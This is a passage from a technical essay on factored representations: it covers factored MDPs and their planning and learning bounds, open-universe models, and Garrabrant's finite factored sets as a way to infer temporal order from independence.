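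The requirements are slightly looser than for a factorisation of the state space. The partitions together must distinguish all states, but some combinations of groups may match no state of the original machine, and the smaller machines never reach those combinations.

### Why the value function does not factor

Guestrin and colleagues warn that compact dynamics and a compact reward do not guarantee a compact value function, even in trivial factored MDPs. Their running example is a system administrator who looks after a network of machines, each either working or failed. At every step the administrator can reboot one machine or do nothing, and earns money for each working machine. In a ring where each machine affects the next, a working machine keeps working with probability 0.95 if the neighbour before it works, and with probability 0.475 if that neighbour has failed. Researchers still use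 this problem, which they call *SysAdmin*, and *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) introduces it as a classic example.

Dependence in the ring spreads with time. Whether a machine works one step from now depends on the current states of two machines, itself and its neighbour. Whether it works two steps from now depends on three, and in a ring of 20, whether it works 19 steps from now depends on all of them. The value function adds up rewards from all future steps, so it can depend on every machine in a complicated way even though each arrow in the network is local.

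The choice of action can make the machines depend on each other even when they are not connected. For example, an administrator has two unconnected machines and can reboot only one per step. Once a machine works, it never fails again. Each working machine earns a reward of 1 per step, and γ is 0.9.

- With both machines working, the value is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 20.
- With one failed, the administrator earns 1 now and reboots the other machine, for a value of 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.
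- With both failed, the administrator earns nothing now and reboots one, for a value of 0.9 × 19 = 17.1.

The first failure lowers the value by 1 and the second lowers it by a further 1.9. If the value function were a sum with one term per machine, both failures would lower it by the same amount and the last value would be 18. That would be right for an administrator who could reboot both machines at once, since 0.9 × 20 = 18. The extra 0.9 is lost because the second machine has to wait. Each action affects the machines separately and the reward is a sum, but the value function is not a sum because the administrator can reboot only one machine at a time.

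### Approximate planning

One response is to group states that have the same value and plan for each group at once. These methods, which Boutilier, Dean and Hanks survey under abstraction and aggregation, work well if a few variables determine the value in most situations, but they can also save nothing. With 20 separate machines like the two above, the value depends only on how many have failed, so there are 21 distinct values. But a decision tree that branches on one machine at a time must branch on all 20 to count the failures, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves. According to Guestrin and colleagues, an earlier method that uses only context-specific structure can be faster than theirs when the value function has much of that structure. When the structure is in the problem but not in the value function, the earlier method may need an exponentially large representation.

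Guestrin and colleagues instead force the value function into a compact form. They approximate it as a weighted sum of basis functions, each with a small scope:

V(x) ≈ w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + wₖhₖ(x).

For 20 machines, we could use one basis function for each machine and a constant, which leaves 21 weights to find instead of 1,048,576 values. For the two machines above, the closest such sum gives 20.225, 18.775 and 17.325 for zero, one and two failures. These values are wrong by 0.225 in every state, but an administrator who always picks the action that looks best under them still follows the optimal policy, which is to reboot a failed machine whenever there is one.

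Finding the weights is difficult because, in one version of the method, they have to satisfy a constraint for every combination of state and action. With 20 machines there are 21 × 2²⁰, or about 22 million, of these. However, all the functions involved have small scopes, so the algorithm can work through the variables one at a time, much as one computes probabilities along a chain in a Bayesian network. This replaces the constraints with a much smaller set that provably has the same solutions. Guestrin and colleagues report experiments on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller 2013, first published in 2000) shows that, under reasonable restrictions, the resulting policy can be written compactly as a decision list, a series of conditions with an action for the first one that holds.

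Approximate planning has weaker guarantees than exact planning. If the approximate version of policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm, settles on a policy, that policy's loss in any state is at most 2γβ/(1 − γ), where β is the largest error the approximation makes over one step. With γ = 0.9, this bound is 18β. β depends on the basis functions, which domain experts typically choose. *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs* (2009) likewise notes that the best provable result for its approximate planner is a bounded distance from the optimum, and that the bound depends on how good the basis functions are.

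No planner is known to be fast on every factored MDP. Osband and Van Roy note in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) that finding the optimal policy may take exponentially long in the most general case, even if the process has a concise description. A good choice of variables can therefore make a model small enough to write down when its optimal policy would still take too long to compute.

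### Learning with a known factorisation

An agent often doesn't know the transition probabilities and has to learn them by acting. One measure of its performance is regret, the reward an optimal policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. Osband and Van Roy start from the known result that any learning algorithm that applies to all MDPs has regret at least proportional to √(SAT) after T steps on some MDP with S states and A actions. Such an algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to SA to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

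An agent that knows the factorisation needs much less data, because observing how one variable changes gives it evidence about every state in which that variable's parents have the same values. Osband and Van Roy give the example of a production line where only a machine's direct neighbours can affect it in a single time step. The agent can learn how each machine behaves without seeing every combination of machine states along the line.

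They analyse two algorithms. Posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over possible models, draws one at the start of each episode and acts as if it were true. The other algorithm keeps the set of models that are compatible with the data so far and acts on the most favourable one, which leads it to try out whatever might turn out well. Both have regret bounds of the form

Ξ × Σⱼ √(|X[Zⱼ]| × |Sⱼ| × T),

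leaving out constants and logarithms. |X[Zⱼ]| is the number of combinations of values of variable j's parents (including any parts of the action that affect it), |Sⱼ| is the number of values of the variable itself, and Ξ measures how much it matters, or how long it takes, to get from one state to another.

For 20 independent parts with two states and two actions each, the whole process has 2²⁰ states and 2²⁰ combined actions. The general lower bound is proportional to about 1,050,000 × √T. The bound for an algorithm given the division into parts is proportional to 20 × 2 × √2 × √T, or about 57 × √T. These figures again omit the constants, logarithms and Ξ, so they show how the bounds scale, not how a particular agent would perform.

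These results assume that the agent knows every variable's parents, observes each term of the reward separately and has a planner that can approximately solve any model it builds. The last assumption sets aside how hard planning is.

The savings also shrink quickly as the number of parents grows. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proves a lower bound on regret that is exponential in the number of parents per variable, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in the worst case. The bound matches the best upper bound known at the time for a given structure, but the algorithm that achieves that upper bound takes exponential time.

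*Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality in Reinforcement Learning Through Approximate Factorization* (Lu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier setting in which the learner can request a sample from any state and action. In earlier results, the number of samples needed was proportional to the sum of the sizes of all the parts. The paper replaces that sum with the size of the largest part in favourable cases. In the model with 20 binary variables and three parents each, the sum for one action is 20 × 8 = 160 and the largest part is 8. The improvement comes from testing several parts with the same sample. If two variables have no parents in common, one sample can set the parents of both to the desired values.

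Lu and colleagues also drop the requirement that the process factorises exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a response to how rarely exact factorisation holds in practice. The approximate version needs fewer samples than a model without structure but gives only an approximate solution. Ignoring a weak dependence adds an error that more data can't remove, so the designer has to balance the size of the parts against accuracy.

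Recent regret bounds concern factorisations in which part of the state is exogenous, meaning that it changes in ways the agent can't influence. Demand for electricity, for example, doesn't depend on how much a power station generates. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) proves a bound on regret over K episodes of H steps. Its main term grows as H√(S•K), where S• is the number of values of the part of the state whose transitions the agent has to estimate. The bound grows only logarithmically with the total number of states and the number of actions. The algorithm follows the policy that looks best under its current estimates. It needs no bonus for exploring, because an agent learns about demand equally fast whatever it does. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) derives a bound that also grows with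 √K when the value function is a weighted sum of features.

### Learning the arrows

If the agent knows the variables but not their parents, it has to find the parents from experience. Rosenberg and Mansour's algorithm, the first with a regret bound for this problem, starts with every possible set of parents up to a given size and discards those inconsistent with the data. If a set contains all the true parents of a variable, adding more variables to the set shouldn't change the variable's predicted next value, apart from sampling error.

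In the room, suppose the agent sets the switch to up many times, from starting states drawn with their original probabilities, and considers the lamp as the only parent of the lamp's next state. When the lamp is off, it will be on at the next step about 86% of the time. If the agent also considers the switch's current position, that figure becomes 100% if the switch was down and 0% if it was up. The agent therefore rejects the lamp as the only parent. Adding the switch doesn't change the predictions for agreement, so the agent keeps agreement as the only parent of its own next state.

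Learning the parents multiplies the regret bound by up to C(n, m) × √L, where n is the number of candidate parents, m is the number of parents per variable and L is the number of combinations of values the parents can take. With 20 candidates and three binary parents, the factor is 1,140 × √8, or about 3,200. The resulting bound is still far better than one that grows with the number of states, and Rosenberg and Mansour leave open whether the factor C(n, m) is necessary. Their experiments suggest that the increase in regret can be much smaller in practice. On a ring of four servers in *SysAdmin*, the algorithm discarded the wrong sets of parents and had about the same regret as one that was given the network in advance. It did much better than an algorithm that did not use the factorisation.

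The algorithm takes the variables as given. If the agent's variables are switch and lamp, the algorithm will correctly learn that the lamp's next state depends on both, but it won't discover agreement as a variable.

### When objects appear and vanish

A list of variables also fixes how many things the model can describe. An office might get a third lamp or lose one, and a robot might meet a new visitor. One remedy is to reserve a variable for each possible lamp, with the values *absent*, *off* and *on*. This works up to the chosen limit, but the model then has to learn separately how each lamp behaves. The numbering of the lamps is also arbitrary. Ten lamps can be assigned to ten variables in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and the model treats two assignments as different states whenever they give the variables different values.

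Diuk, Cohen and Littman (2008), in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the first of these problems by describing a state as a collection of objects. Each object's class determines which attributes it has. In their version of a standard problem in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid, the objects are the taxi, the passenger, the destination and the walls. The effect of an action depends on relations between objects. For example, driving north moves the taxi up one cell unless it is touching a wall to the north. This rule applies to every cell, and to a larger grid with different walls, whereas a model that represents only the taxi's coordinates has to learn separately for each cell whether the taxi can drive north.

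The agent in this approach can see which objects there are, but agents often can't. For example, two blips on a radar screen may come from two aircraft or from the same aircraft at different times. *BLOG: Probabilistic Models with Unknown Objects* (Milch et al., 2005) introduces a language for such cases. A model in this language specifies how many objects of each type there are likely to be and how their attributes and relations arise. Such models are called open-universe models because they don't assume a known list of objects.

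An example in the paper is an urn with an unknown number of balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back, and each observation of a colour is wrong with probability 0.2. In a simplified version, the urn is equally likely to hold one ball or two, and each ball is equally likely to be blue or green. The first draw looks blue and the second green. If there is one ball, exactly one of the observations must be wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If there are two, the draws are equally likely to be of the same ball or of different balls. The probability that the colours seem to differ is 0.32 for the same ball and 0.5 for different balls, which averages 0.41. The probability of two balls therefore rises from 50% to 0.41/(0.41 + 0.32), or about 56%.

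The second ball's colour is a variable only in states with a second ball. To make it a function on the whole state space, the modeller must give it an extra value such as *none*. But then some colour values can't occur with some numbers of balls, so the two variables can't both belong to a factorisation in the strict sense. If there is no upper limit on the number of balls, no finite list of colour variables is long enough. The modeller can still write a finite set of rules that determine which variables exist in each world, and Milch and colleagues prove that a well-formed model of this kind defines a single probability distribution over all the possible worlds.

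## Finite factored sets: starting from states instead of variables

Bayesian networks and factored MDPs begin with a list of variables. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects to this starting point. Judea Pearl's methods can often infer from a joint distribution which variables come before others in time. Garrabrant argues that these inferences depend quite a bit on the list of variables, though people usually credit the distribution. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may then reason with the wrong variables.

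Garrabrant starts instead with a finite set of states and a probability for each one. Every partition of the set is a candidate variable, so the room with the switch and the lamp has fifteen. Many of these variables determine one another; for example, switch and lamp together determine agreement. Pearl's methods for inferring order from observations alone don't handle variables related in this way.

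### Why graphs fail with derived variables

Garrabrant and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an average and a noisy effect of it. Suppose the quantities are the temperatures of several rooms, and a meter displays their mean plus a random error. Three facts hold:

- Given the mean, the meter reading provides no further information about the individual temperatures.
- Given the individual temperatures, the reading provides no further information about the mean, because the temperatures already determine it.
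- If nothing is given, the reading does provide information about the temperatures and the mean.

The obvious graph is temperatures → mean → reading. It shows the first fact but not the second, because d-separation never separates two variables connected by an arrow. If the second arrow starts at the temperatures instead of the mean, the graph shows the second fact but not the first.

No other graph does better, because d-separation satisfies a rule called intersection. If a graph separates the reading from the temperatures given the mean, and from the mean given the temperatures, it must also separate the reading from both when nothing is given. A graph that shows the first two facts therefore can't show that the reading depends on the temperatures and the mean. Probability distributions satisfy the same rule if every combination of values has a positive probability, but a derived variable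 makes some combinations impossible, so the rule can fail.

Leaving the mean out would avoid the contradiction, but the graph would have no node for it, just as a network over pixels has no node for an object. An older extension of d-separation, called D-separation (capital D), lets the modeller mark a node as a function of its parents. Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, points out that this criterion does not specify which function.

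In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an episode of Filan's podcast, Garrabrant also gave a philosophical reason for abandoning graphs. If two variables are exact copies of each other, he sees no sense in asking which of them a third variable responds to, yet a graph needs an arrow from one or the other. He calls his view "variable non-realism", meaning that a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. He was unsure whether this or the trouble with derived variables was his real disagreement with Pearl.

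### Factorising a set

Garrabrant defines a factorisation of a set as a collection of partitions, called factors, such that if one group is chosen from each, the chosen groups always have exactly one element in common. Each factor must be nontrivial, meaning that it has more than one group. A factorisation expresses the set as a product, just as a partition expresses it as a sum of separate groups.

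The room's four states have four factorisations. Three of them use two factors chosen from switch, lamp and agreement. The fourth is trivial, with a single factor that puts each state in its own group.

Multiplying together the number of groups in each factor always gives the number of states, so a prime number of states allows only the factorisation with a single factor. Otherwise the number of factorisations grows quickly. Eight states have 1,681 factorisations, of which 840 consist of a two-valued and a four-valued factor, 840 consist of three two-valued factors and one has a single factor. Sixteen states have 181,880,899,201 factorisations. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't list these numbers, and added them.

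The definition is strict. Three true-or-false variables have eight combinations of values, but if one combination is impossible, seven states remain. Because seven is prime, the only factorisation of those states is the trivial one.

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorisations. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant describes the factors as a "preferred basis", a choice of which variables are primitive and which are built from them. When probabilities are involved, he thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness. A distribution on a factored set must therefore make the factors independent, so that the probability of each state is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. With the room's original probabilities, switch and agreement are the only pair that is independent in this way.

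### History, independence and time

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. If the room's factors are switch and agreement, each factor's history contains only that factor, and the lamp's history contains both. A variable that has the same value in every state has an empty history.

A variable always has a single smallest set of factors that determines it, because the factors combine freely. Suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each determine the variable, and that two states *s* and *t* agree on every factor that C and D share. Since the factors combine freely, there is a third state with the values of *s* for the factors in C and the values of *t* for the rest. This state matches *s* on all of C and *t* on all of D, so the variable has the same value in all three states. The shared factors alone therefore determine the variable.

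This argument would fail if switch, lamp and agreement were all factors. The lamp would determine itself, and switch and agreement together would also determine it, but these two sets have no factor in common.

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant's 2021 paper calls this orthogonality. One variable is structurally before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains at least one more factor. In the room, the switch and agreement are structurally independent, and both are strictly before the lamp.

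This "time" is the order in which variables are determined. If someone reveals the values of the factors one by one, in any sequence, an earlier variable is always settled no later than a later one. The order can also be defined using only structural independence. X is before Y exactly when every variable that is structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X.

It follows that a coarse variable never comes after a finer version of itself. Whether a room is warm or cold comes no later than its exact temperature. Garrabrant hopes to use this to remove loops from descriptions of decisions. A Go player predicts what will follow from a move, the prediction influences the move, and the move influences what follows. Treating the prediction and the outcome as one variable would create a cycle, but if the prediction is a coarse version of the outcome, the order can be prediction,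 move, outcome. Filan objected that predictions are sometimes wrong, so they aren't functions of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that a high-level model can still treat such relationships as exact, much as we treat two calculators as always giving the same answer.

### Histories given an event

Conditioning complicates the definition of history. Suppose someone tosses two independent coins and reports only that they landed the same way. This leaves two states, heads–heads and tails–tails. The first coin's factor still determines how the first coin landed, but it no longer varies independently of the second coin's factor.

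The conditional definition therefore adds a second requirement. Given an event C, a set of factors J generates a variable if

- the values of the factors in J determine the variable within C, and
- every combination of values that J can take in C occurs there with every combination that the other factors can take.

The history given C is the smallest set that generates the variable. In the example, each coin can still land either way, so if J contained only the first coin, the second requirement would hold only if all four states were still possible. The report leaves two, so only the set with both coins qualifies. Each coin's history given the report therefore contains both factors, so the coins are not structurally independent. If the report had been that the first coin landed heads, the first coin's history would be empty and the second coin's would contain only its own factor, so the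 coins would still be structurally independent.

X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories given each value of Z share no factor. This definition correctly handles the example of the mean, where the factors are the individual temperatures and the meter's error.

| What is given | History of the temperatures | History of the mean | History of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all the temperature factors | all the temperature factors | all the temperature factors and the error |
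| The mean | temperature factors only | empty | the error |
| The temperatures | empty | empty | the error |

The reading shares no factor with the temperatures in the second row or the mean in the third, but it does share one in the first row. These are the three facts that no graph could show together.

### The fundamental theorem

Garrabrant proves that X and Y are structurally independent given Z if and only if they are independent given Z in every distribution that makes the factors independent. He calls this the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. It corresponds to the soundness and completeness of d-separation for graphs, but it covers every variable on the state space, including derived ones.

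The proof turns events into polynomials. With switch and agreement as the factors, *u* and *d* stand for the switch being up or down, and *y* and *n* stand for agreement being *yes* or *no*. The polynomial of a state is the product of its two letters, and the polynomial of an event is the sum of its states' polynomials.

| Event | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| Any state | (u + d)(y + n) |
| Switch up | u(y + n) |
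| Agreement | y(u + d) |
| Switch up and agreement | uy |
| Lamp on | uy + dn |

Two events are independent if the product of their polynomials equals the polynomial of their overlap times the polynomial for any state. For "switch up" and "agreement", both products are uy(u + d)(y + n), so the events are independent whatever probabilities we substitute for the letters. For "switch up" and "lamp on", the overlap is again uy, and the condition is

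u(y + n)(uy + dn) = uy(u + d)(y + n).

Cancelling u(y + n) leaves uy + dn = uy + dy, or d(n − y) = 0. If the switch is sometimes down, this holds only when agreement and disagreement are equally likely. Switch and lamp are therefore independent in some distributions, but not in all.

In general, if the histories of two variables share no factor, their polynomials split into parts with separate letters, and the two sides of the condition are equal. For the converse, suppose two variables are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Then the two sides are equal for all positive values of the letters, so they must be the same polynomial. One can then compare their irreducible factors, much as one compares the prime factors of equal whole numbers.

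With conditioning, the polynomial of the event Z = z splits into irreducible pieces, each corresponding to a block of factors that the event makes inseparable. For example, the polynomial of "lamp on" is a single piece, uy + dn, so the event ties the switch to agreement. Garrabrant shows that, because a piece can't be split, it must divide all the polynomials for X within the event, or all those for Y. The block then lies outside that variable's history, so no factor can be in both histories.

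Garrabrant and colleagues give a newer proof, which Mayer developed, based on which factors matter. A factor is relevant to an event A given C if changing that factor's probabilities alone can change P(A | C). Suppose P and Q are two distributions that differ in one factor only. Their average also makes the factors independent. If A and B are independent given C in all three distributions, some algebra gives

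[P(A | C) − Q(A | C)] × [P(B | C) − Q(B | C)] = 0.

So changing one factor can't affect the probabilities of both A and B. Most of the remaining work is showing that the history contains exactly the relevant factors.

Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthen the theorem. If an independence holds throughout any open region of the allowed distributions, however small, it holds in every allowed distribution. An independence that isn't structural therefore depends on exact probabilities, and arbitrarily small changes to them can destroy it.

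### Factored space models

Because a strict factorisation of the observed states may not exist, Garrabrant's 2021 paper already allows a model to have more states than anyone can observe. A model consists of a factored set and a function that maps each element of the set to an observed state. Several elements can map to the same observed state, in which case observation can't distinguish between them.

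In 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues reformulated this idea as factored space models. Such a model fits a distribution if some choice of independent probabilities for the factors gives every observed state the same probability as the distribution does. Every distribution has at least a trivial model, with a single factor whose values are the observed states.

Any Bayesian network can be converted into a factored space model. The construction creates one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. This factor specifies the value that the variable would take if its parents had those values. A network in which the switch causes the lamp gives three factors with two values each:

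- whether the switch is up
- what the lamp does if the switch is up
- what the lamp does if the switch is down.

The model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 elements, two for each of the four observed states. For example, if the switch is up and the lamp is on, the third factor could have either value. The model reproduces the original probabilities if the switch is up with probability 0.6, the second factor is *on* with probability 0.9 and the third is *on* with probability 0.1.

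The switch's history contains the first factor and the lamp's contains all three, so the switch is strictly before the lamp. In general, two sets of nodes are d-separated in the network exactly when they are structurally independent in the new model, and a node's ancestors are the nodes strictly before it. Mayer notes that d-separation and the ancestor relation together determine the graph, so the conversion loses no information.

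It does increase the number of states. The student network from Koller and Friedman's book has 48 observed states and becomes a model with 11 factors and 10,368 elements. The model still needs only 15 probabilities.

The reverse conversion isn't always possible. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if some graph is a perfect map of a distribution, some factored space model is too, but that for some distributions only a factored space model is. Their smallest example is a variable with three values, 0, 1 and 2, together with the derived variable "greater than 0". Given the first variable, the second is constant and therefore independent of itself. A factored space model represents this independence with an empty history, but a graph can't represent it because a node can't be separated from itself.

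### Inferring that the switch comes before the lamp

To infer order from data, Garrabrant starts from a list of observed independencies and dependencies. He considers only models in which variables listed as independent are structurally independent and variables listed as dependent are not. He infers that one variable comes before another if it does so in all of these models, including those with extra hidden states.

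In his simplest example, the observed states are strings of two bits. If the first bit represents the switch and the second the lamp, agreement is whether the two bits are equal. The argument uses only two facts: the switch and agreement are independent, and agreement varies. It has four steps.

1. Lamp and agreement together determine the switch. Every factor in the switch's history is therefore in the lamp's history or agreement's.
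2. Switch and agreement are independent, so no factor is in both of their histories. The switch's history must lie entirely within the lamp's.
3. The same reasoning with switch and agreement exchanged puts agreement's history within the lamp's too.
4. Agreement varies, so its history contains at least one factor. This factor is in the lamp's history but not in the switch's. The switch is therefore strictly before the lamp.

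We can't draw this conclusion from a Bayesian network over switch and lamp, because an arrow in either direction fits the probabilities equally well. In the factored approach, the evidence comes from a third variable, agreement, which the network doesn't include.

The conclusion depends on treating the independence of switch and agreement as structural. At least three models reproduce the room's probabilities exactly, and the independence is structural in only one of them.

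| Model | Probabilities it needs | Why switch and agreement are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Switch and agreement are the factors | 2 | they are separate factors |
| Switch causes lamp | 3 | the lamp happens to be as reliable with the switch up as with it down |
| Lamp causes switch | 3 | all three numbers happen to balance |

In the third model, the lamp is on with probability 0.58, and the switch is up about 93% of the time when the lamp is on and 14% when it is off. If the lamp were on 50% of the time and the other two numbers stayed the same, agreement would occur 87% of the time with the switch up and 93% with it down, so agreement would no longer be independent of the switch's position. Garrabrant's method rules out this model because the independence depends on the probabilities happening to have the right values.

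The method also rejects the second model, although that model puts the switch and lamp in the same order. In that model, the history of agreement contains all three factors, so it overlaps with the history of the switch. Whether an independence is structural or accidental therefore depends on the model, not just the probabilities.

A longer example adds a third bit, the reading of a light sensor that depends on the lamp but sometimes errs. The reading depends on the switch and on agreement, but is independent of each once we know whether the lamp is on. Garrabrant proves that if these facts hold, and switch and agreement are independent, then the switch comes before the lamp and the lamp before the reading. To show that the facts are consistent, he constructs a model with twelve elements for eight observed states. In terms of the room, its factors are switch, agreement and a sensor factor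 with three values: always read *off*, always read *on*, or copy the lamp. When the reading matches the lamp, an observer can't tell whether the sensor copied the lamp or always gives that reading.

### When the order disappears

The inference fails if the switch is up exactly half the time. If the lamp still agrees with the switch 90% of the time, (up, on) and (down, off) each have probability 0.45, and the other two states each have probability 0.05. The lamp is on half the time, and the probability that it is on and agrees with the switch is 0.45 = 0.5 × 0.9. Lamp and agreement are therefore independent, as are switch and agreement.

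No factored model can make both independencies structural. If one did, agreement's history would share no factor with the switch's or the lamp's. But switch and lamp together determine agreement, so every factor in agreement's history must be in at least one of theirs. Agreement's history would then have to be empty, which is impossible because agreement varies.

One of the two independencies must therefore be accidental. If switch and agreement are structurally independent, the switch comes before the lamp. If lamp and agreement are structurally independent, the lamp comes before the switch. The probabilities stay the same when we exchange switch and lamp, so they give no evidence for either order.

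A nearly balanced switch causes a practical version of the same problem. If it is up 51% of the time, lamp and agreement are slightly dependent. The probability that the lamp is on and agrees is 0.459, while it would be 0.457 if they were independent. A gap that small would take about 28,000 observations to reach two standard errors, compared with about 270 for the original 60%.

Two fair coins are an even more symmetrical case. The coins are independent of each other, and each is independent of whether the two match. If each coin is a factor, only the independence between the coins is structural. If the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the coins are still independent of each other, but the first coin is no longer independent of whether they match. Garrabrant and colleagues bias the first coin to 51% instead, in which case whether the coins match depends on the second coin but is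 still independent of the first.

Garrabrant acknowledges that his framework has no reasonable way to treat four equally likely states like these. One use he had in mind was to infer which logical facts determine others from the probabilities an agent assigns to logical sentences. He considers the framework's limitation a major obstacle to that use, because he expects approximately uniform distributions to be common there.

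Independencies of this kind can also arise by design. In another example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone flips the bits of a message wherever a string of random, equally likely bits has a 1, as a one-time pad does. The result is independent of the message, so someone without the random string can learn nothing about the message from it. The message still influences the result, and anyone who has both the result and the random string can recover the message. Anyone using a method that treats the observed independence as structural would wrongly conclude that the encrypted text shares no source of randomness with the message, even though it was computed from the message.

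### What the method still assumes

Garrabrant claims that starting from states requires "fewer ontological assumptions" than starting from variables. This is true in that nobody has to list the variables in advance, since the method considers every partition of the observed states. But someone still has to choose the observed states, and that choice determines which variables the method can consider.

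Suppose an observer of the room can see the switch only when the lamp is on. When the lamp is off, the switch's two positions look the same, so the observer sees three states: (up, on), (down, on) and dark. If all three have positive probability, no two variables that vary across them can be independent, because some pair of their values never occurs together even though each value has positive probability. The switch and the lamp work as before, but the evidence for their order has disappeared because the observer can't distinguish two of the original states.

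The method can also choose different primitive variables than people would. Garrabrant applies it to a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about grue and bleen. A symbol is 0 or 1, and its colour is blue or green, independently of the number. We could describe the symbol by its number and colour, or define "bleen" as a blue 0 or a green 1 and "grue" as a green 0 or a blue 1. Because number and colour are independent, the method treats them as primitive and the grue–bleen distinction as derived. Garrabrant takes this to be part of what makes number and colour better concepts.

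This example has the same structure as the room. Switch and agreement correspond to number and colour, and the lamp corresponds to grue and bleen. The method makes agreement primitive, although most people would call the lamp a natural object and agreement an artificial construct. This is a useful discovery if agreement represents the condition of the wiring. Independence identifies separate sources of variation, which may not be the things we care about.

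Requiring the factors to be independent is another assumption. It often means that the factors are not the familiar variables. In the three-factor model of switch and lamp, for example, one factor is "what the lamp does if the switch is down", which nobody observes while the switch is up. The assumption doesn't exclude any distribution, because hidden states can always account for a dependence, as they do in this model.

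The 2021 theory also covers only finite sets. Garrabrant gives an example with infinitely many coins where the fundamental theorem would fail. The variables "did every coin land heads?" and "did every coin land tails?" both depend on every coin, so they shouldn't be structurally independent. But if the coins are independent, at least one of the two events has probability zero. The corresponding variable is then constant with probability one, which makes the two variables independent in every allowed distribution.

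Mayer extends the theory to any number of factors with any range of values by fixing a reference distribution. The theorem then covers only distributions that give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference distribution. In the coin example, one of the two events has probability zero under the reference distribution, so the corresponding variable counts as constant from the start.

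It is also impossible to define a history for one value of a continuous variable at a time, because the variable usually takes each exact value with probability zero. Mayer instead defines the histories for all values together, as a random set of factors that can differ from one outcome to another. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their sets share no factor, except possibly in outcomes with total probability zero. Mayer proves that this is equivalent to independence in every allowed distribution, and uses the criterion to find a causal direction in a toy example.

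These results show how to test independence in a given model, but not how to find the order that holds in every possible model. The 2021 paper leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a particular order follows from a list of independencies. Checking every model up to a certain size would be enough if larger models provably never changed the answer, but Garrabrant had no such bound. Without one, a search through models can find a counterexample to an order but can never confirm that the order always holds. Confirming it takes a proof like the four-step argument above, and Garrabrant didn't know whether a search for such proofs could be made efficient.

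He also suggests that order might be inferred without any independencies. A model with *n* two-valued factors has *n* adjustable probabilities, whereas an unrestricted distribution over N observed states has N − 1. With three such factors and six observed states, for example, the model has three adjustable probabilities and the unrestricted distribution has five. The model can therefore produce only distributions that satisfy extra equations, and data that satisfied them would be evidence for the model even if no two variables were independent.

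## What a factorisation adds to the joint distribution

A joint distribution already assigns a probability to every state, so it isn't obvious what a factorisation can add. The answer may differ for variables and arrows. We can ask what variables add to a list of probabilities over unlabelled states, and what arrows add to a joint distribution over named variables.

Dependence is a relation between variables, so a list of probabilities for unlabelled states doesn't determine whether the switch and lamp are dependent. Suppose we know only that the room has four states, with probabilities 0.54, 0.36, 0.06 and 0.04. In the original room, 0.36 is the probability of (down, off), and the switch and lamp are strongly dependent. But the same list also fits a room where 0.36 is the probability of (up, off), 0.06 of (down, on) and 0.04 of (down, off). In that room, the switch is up 90% of the time,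 the lamp is on 60% of the time, and the two are independent. The probabilities can still give some evidence about which variables to use, and Garrabrant's method builds on such evidence.

The joint distribution of switch and lamp fits an arrow in either direction, so the direction must either express something beyond the four probabilities or express nothing. A factorisation might add brevity, predictions about interventions, stability when circumstances change, or a way to count the respects in which two states differ.

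### Brevity

On the most modest view, a factorisation only compresses the joint distribution. A standard way to score a compression is to add the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with it. Suppose we store each probability in 10 bits. A network with an arrow between switch and lamp needs three probabilities, or 30 bits, and a network without the arrow needs two, or 20 bits. The network without the arrow treats switch and lamp as independent, so the best code based on it uses an average of 1.95 bits to record an observation of the room, compared with 1.44 with the arrow. After 20 observations, the arrow has saved more than the 10 bits it added to the model.

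A network over switch and agreement does better than both, with 20 bits for the model and 1.44 bits for each observation. We can therefore use description length to compare sets of variables as well as graphs. On the compression view, the best ontology has the lowest total description length.

A distribution can have a short description without factorising well. For example, a panel might have 20 lamps, of which exactly ten are lit at any time, with every such arrangement equally likely. These facts fix the probability of all 2²⁰ combinations. But in a network over the lamps, each lamp needs all the earlier ones as parents, because its chance of being lit depends on how many of them are lit. The network becomes small if we add variables for the running count of lit lamps.

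Kolmogorov complexity makes description length almost independent of the choice of code. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and stops. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) defines the complexity of a distribution as the length of the shortest program that computes the probability of any given state to any requested precision. This length is a property of the distribution, so it is the same whichever way we draw the arrow between switch and lamp.

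Description length can favour one causal direction over another only if the description must be in separate parts. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) postulates that if a graph shows the true causal structure, the shortest description of the joint distribution consists of separate descriptions of each variable's probabilities given its parents. In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) argue that the complexity of these conditional probabilities can select among graphs that fit the data equally well.

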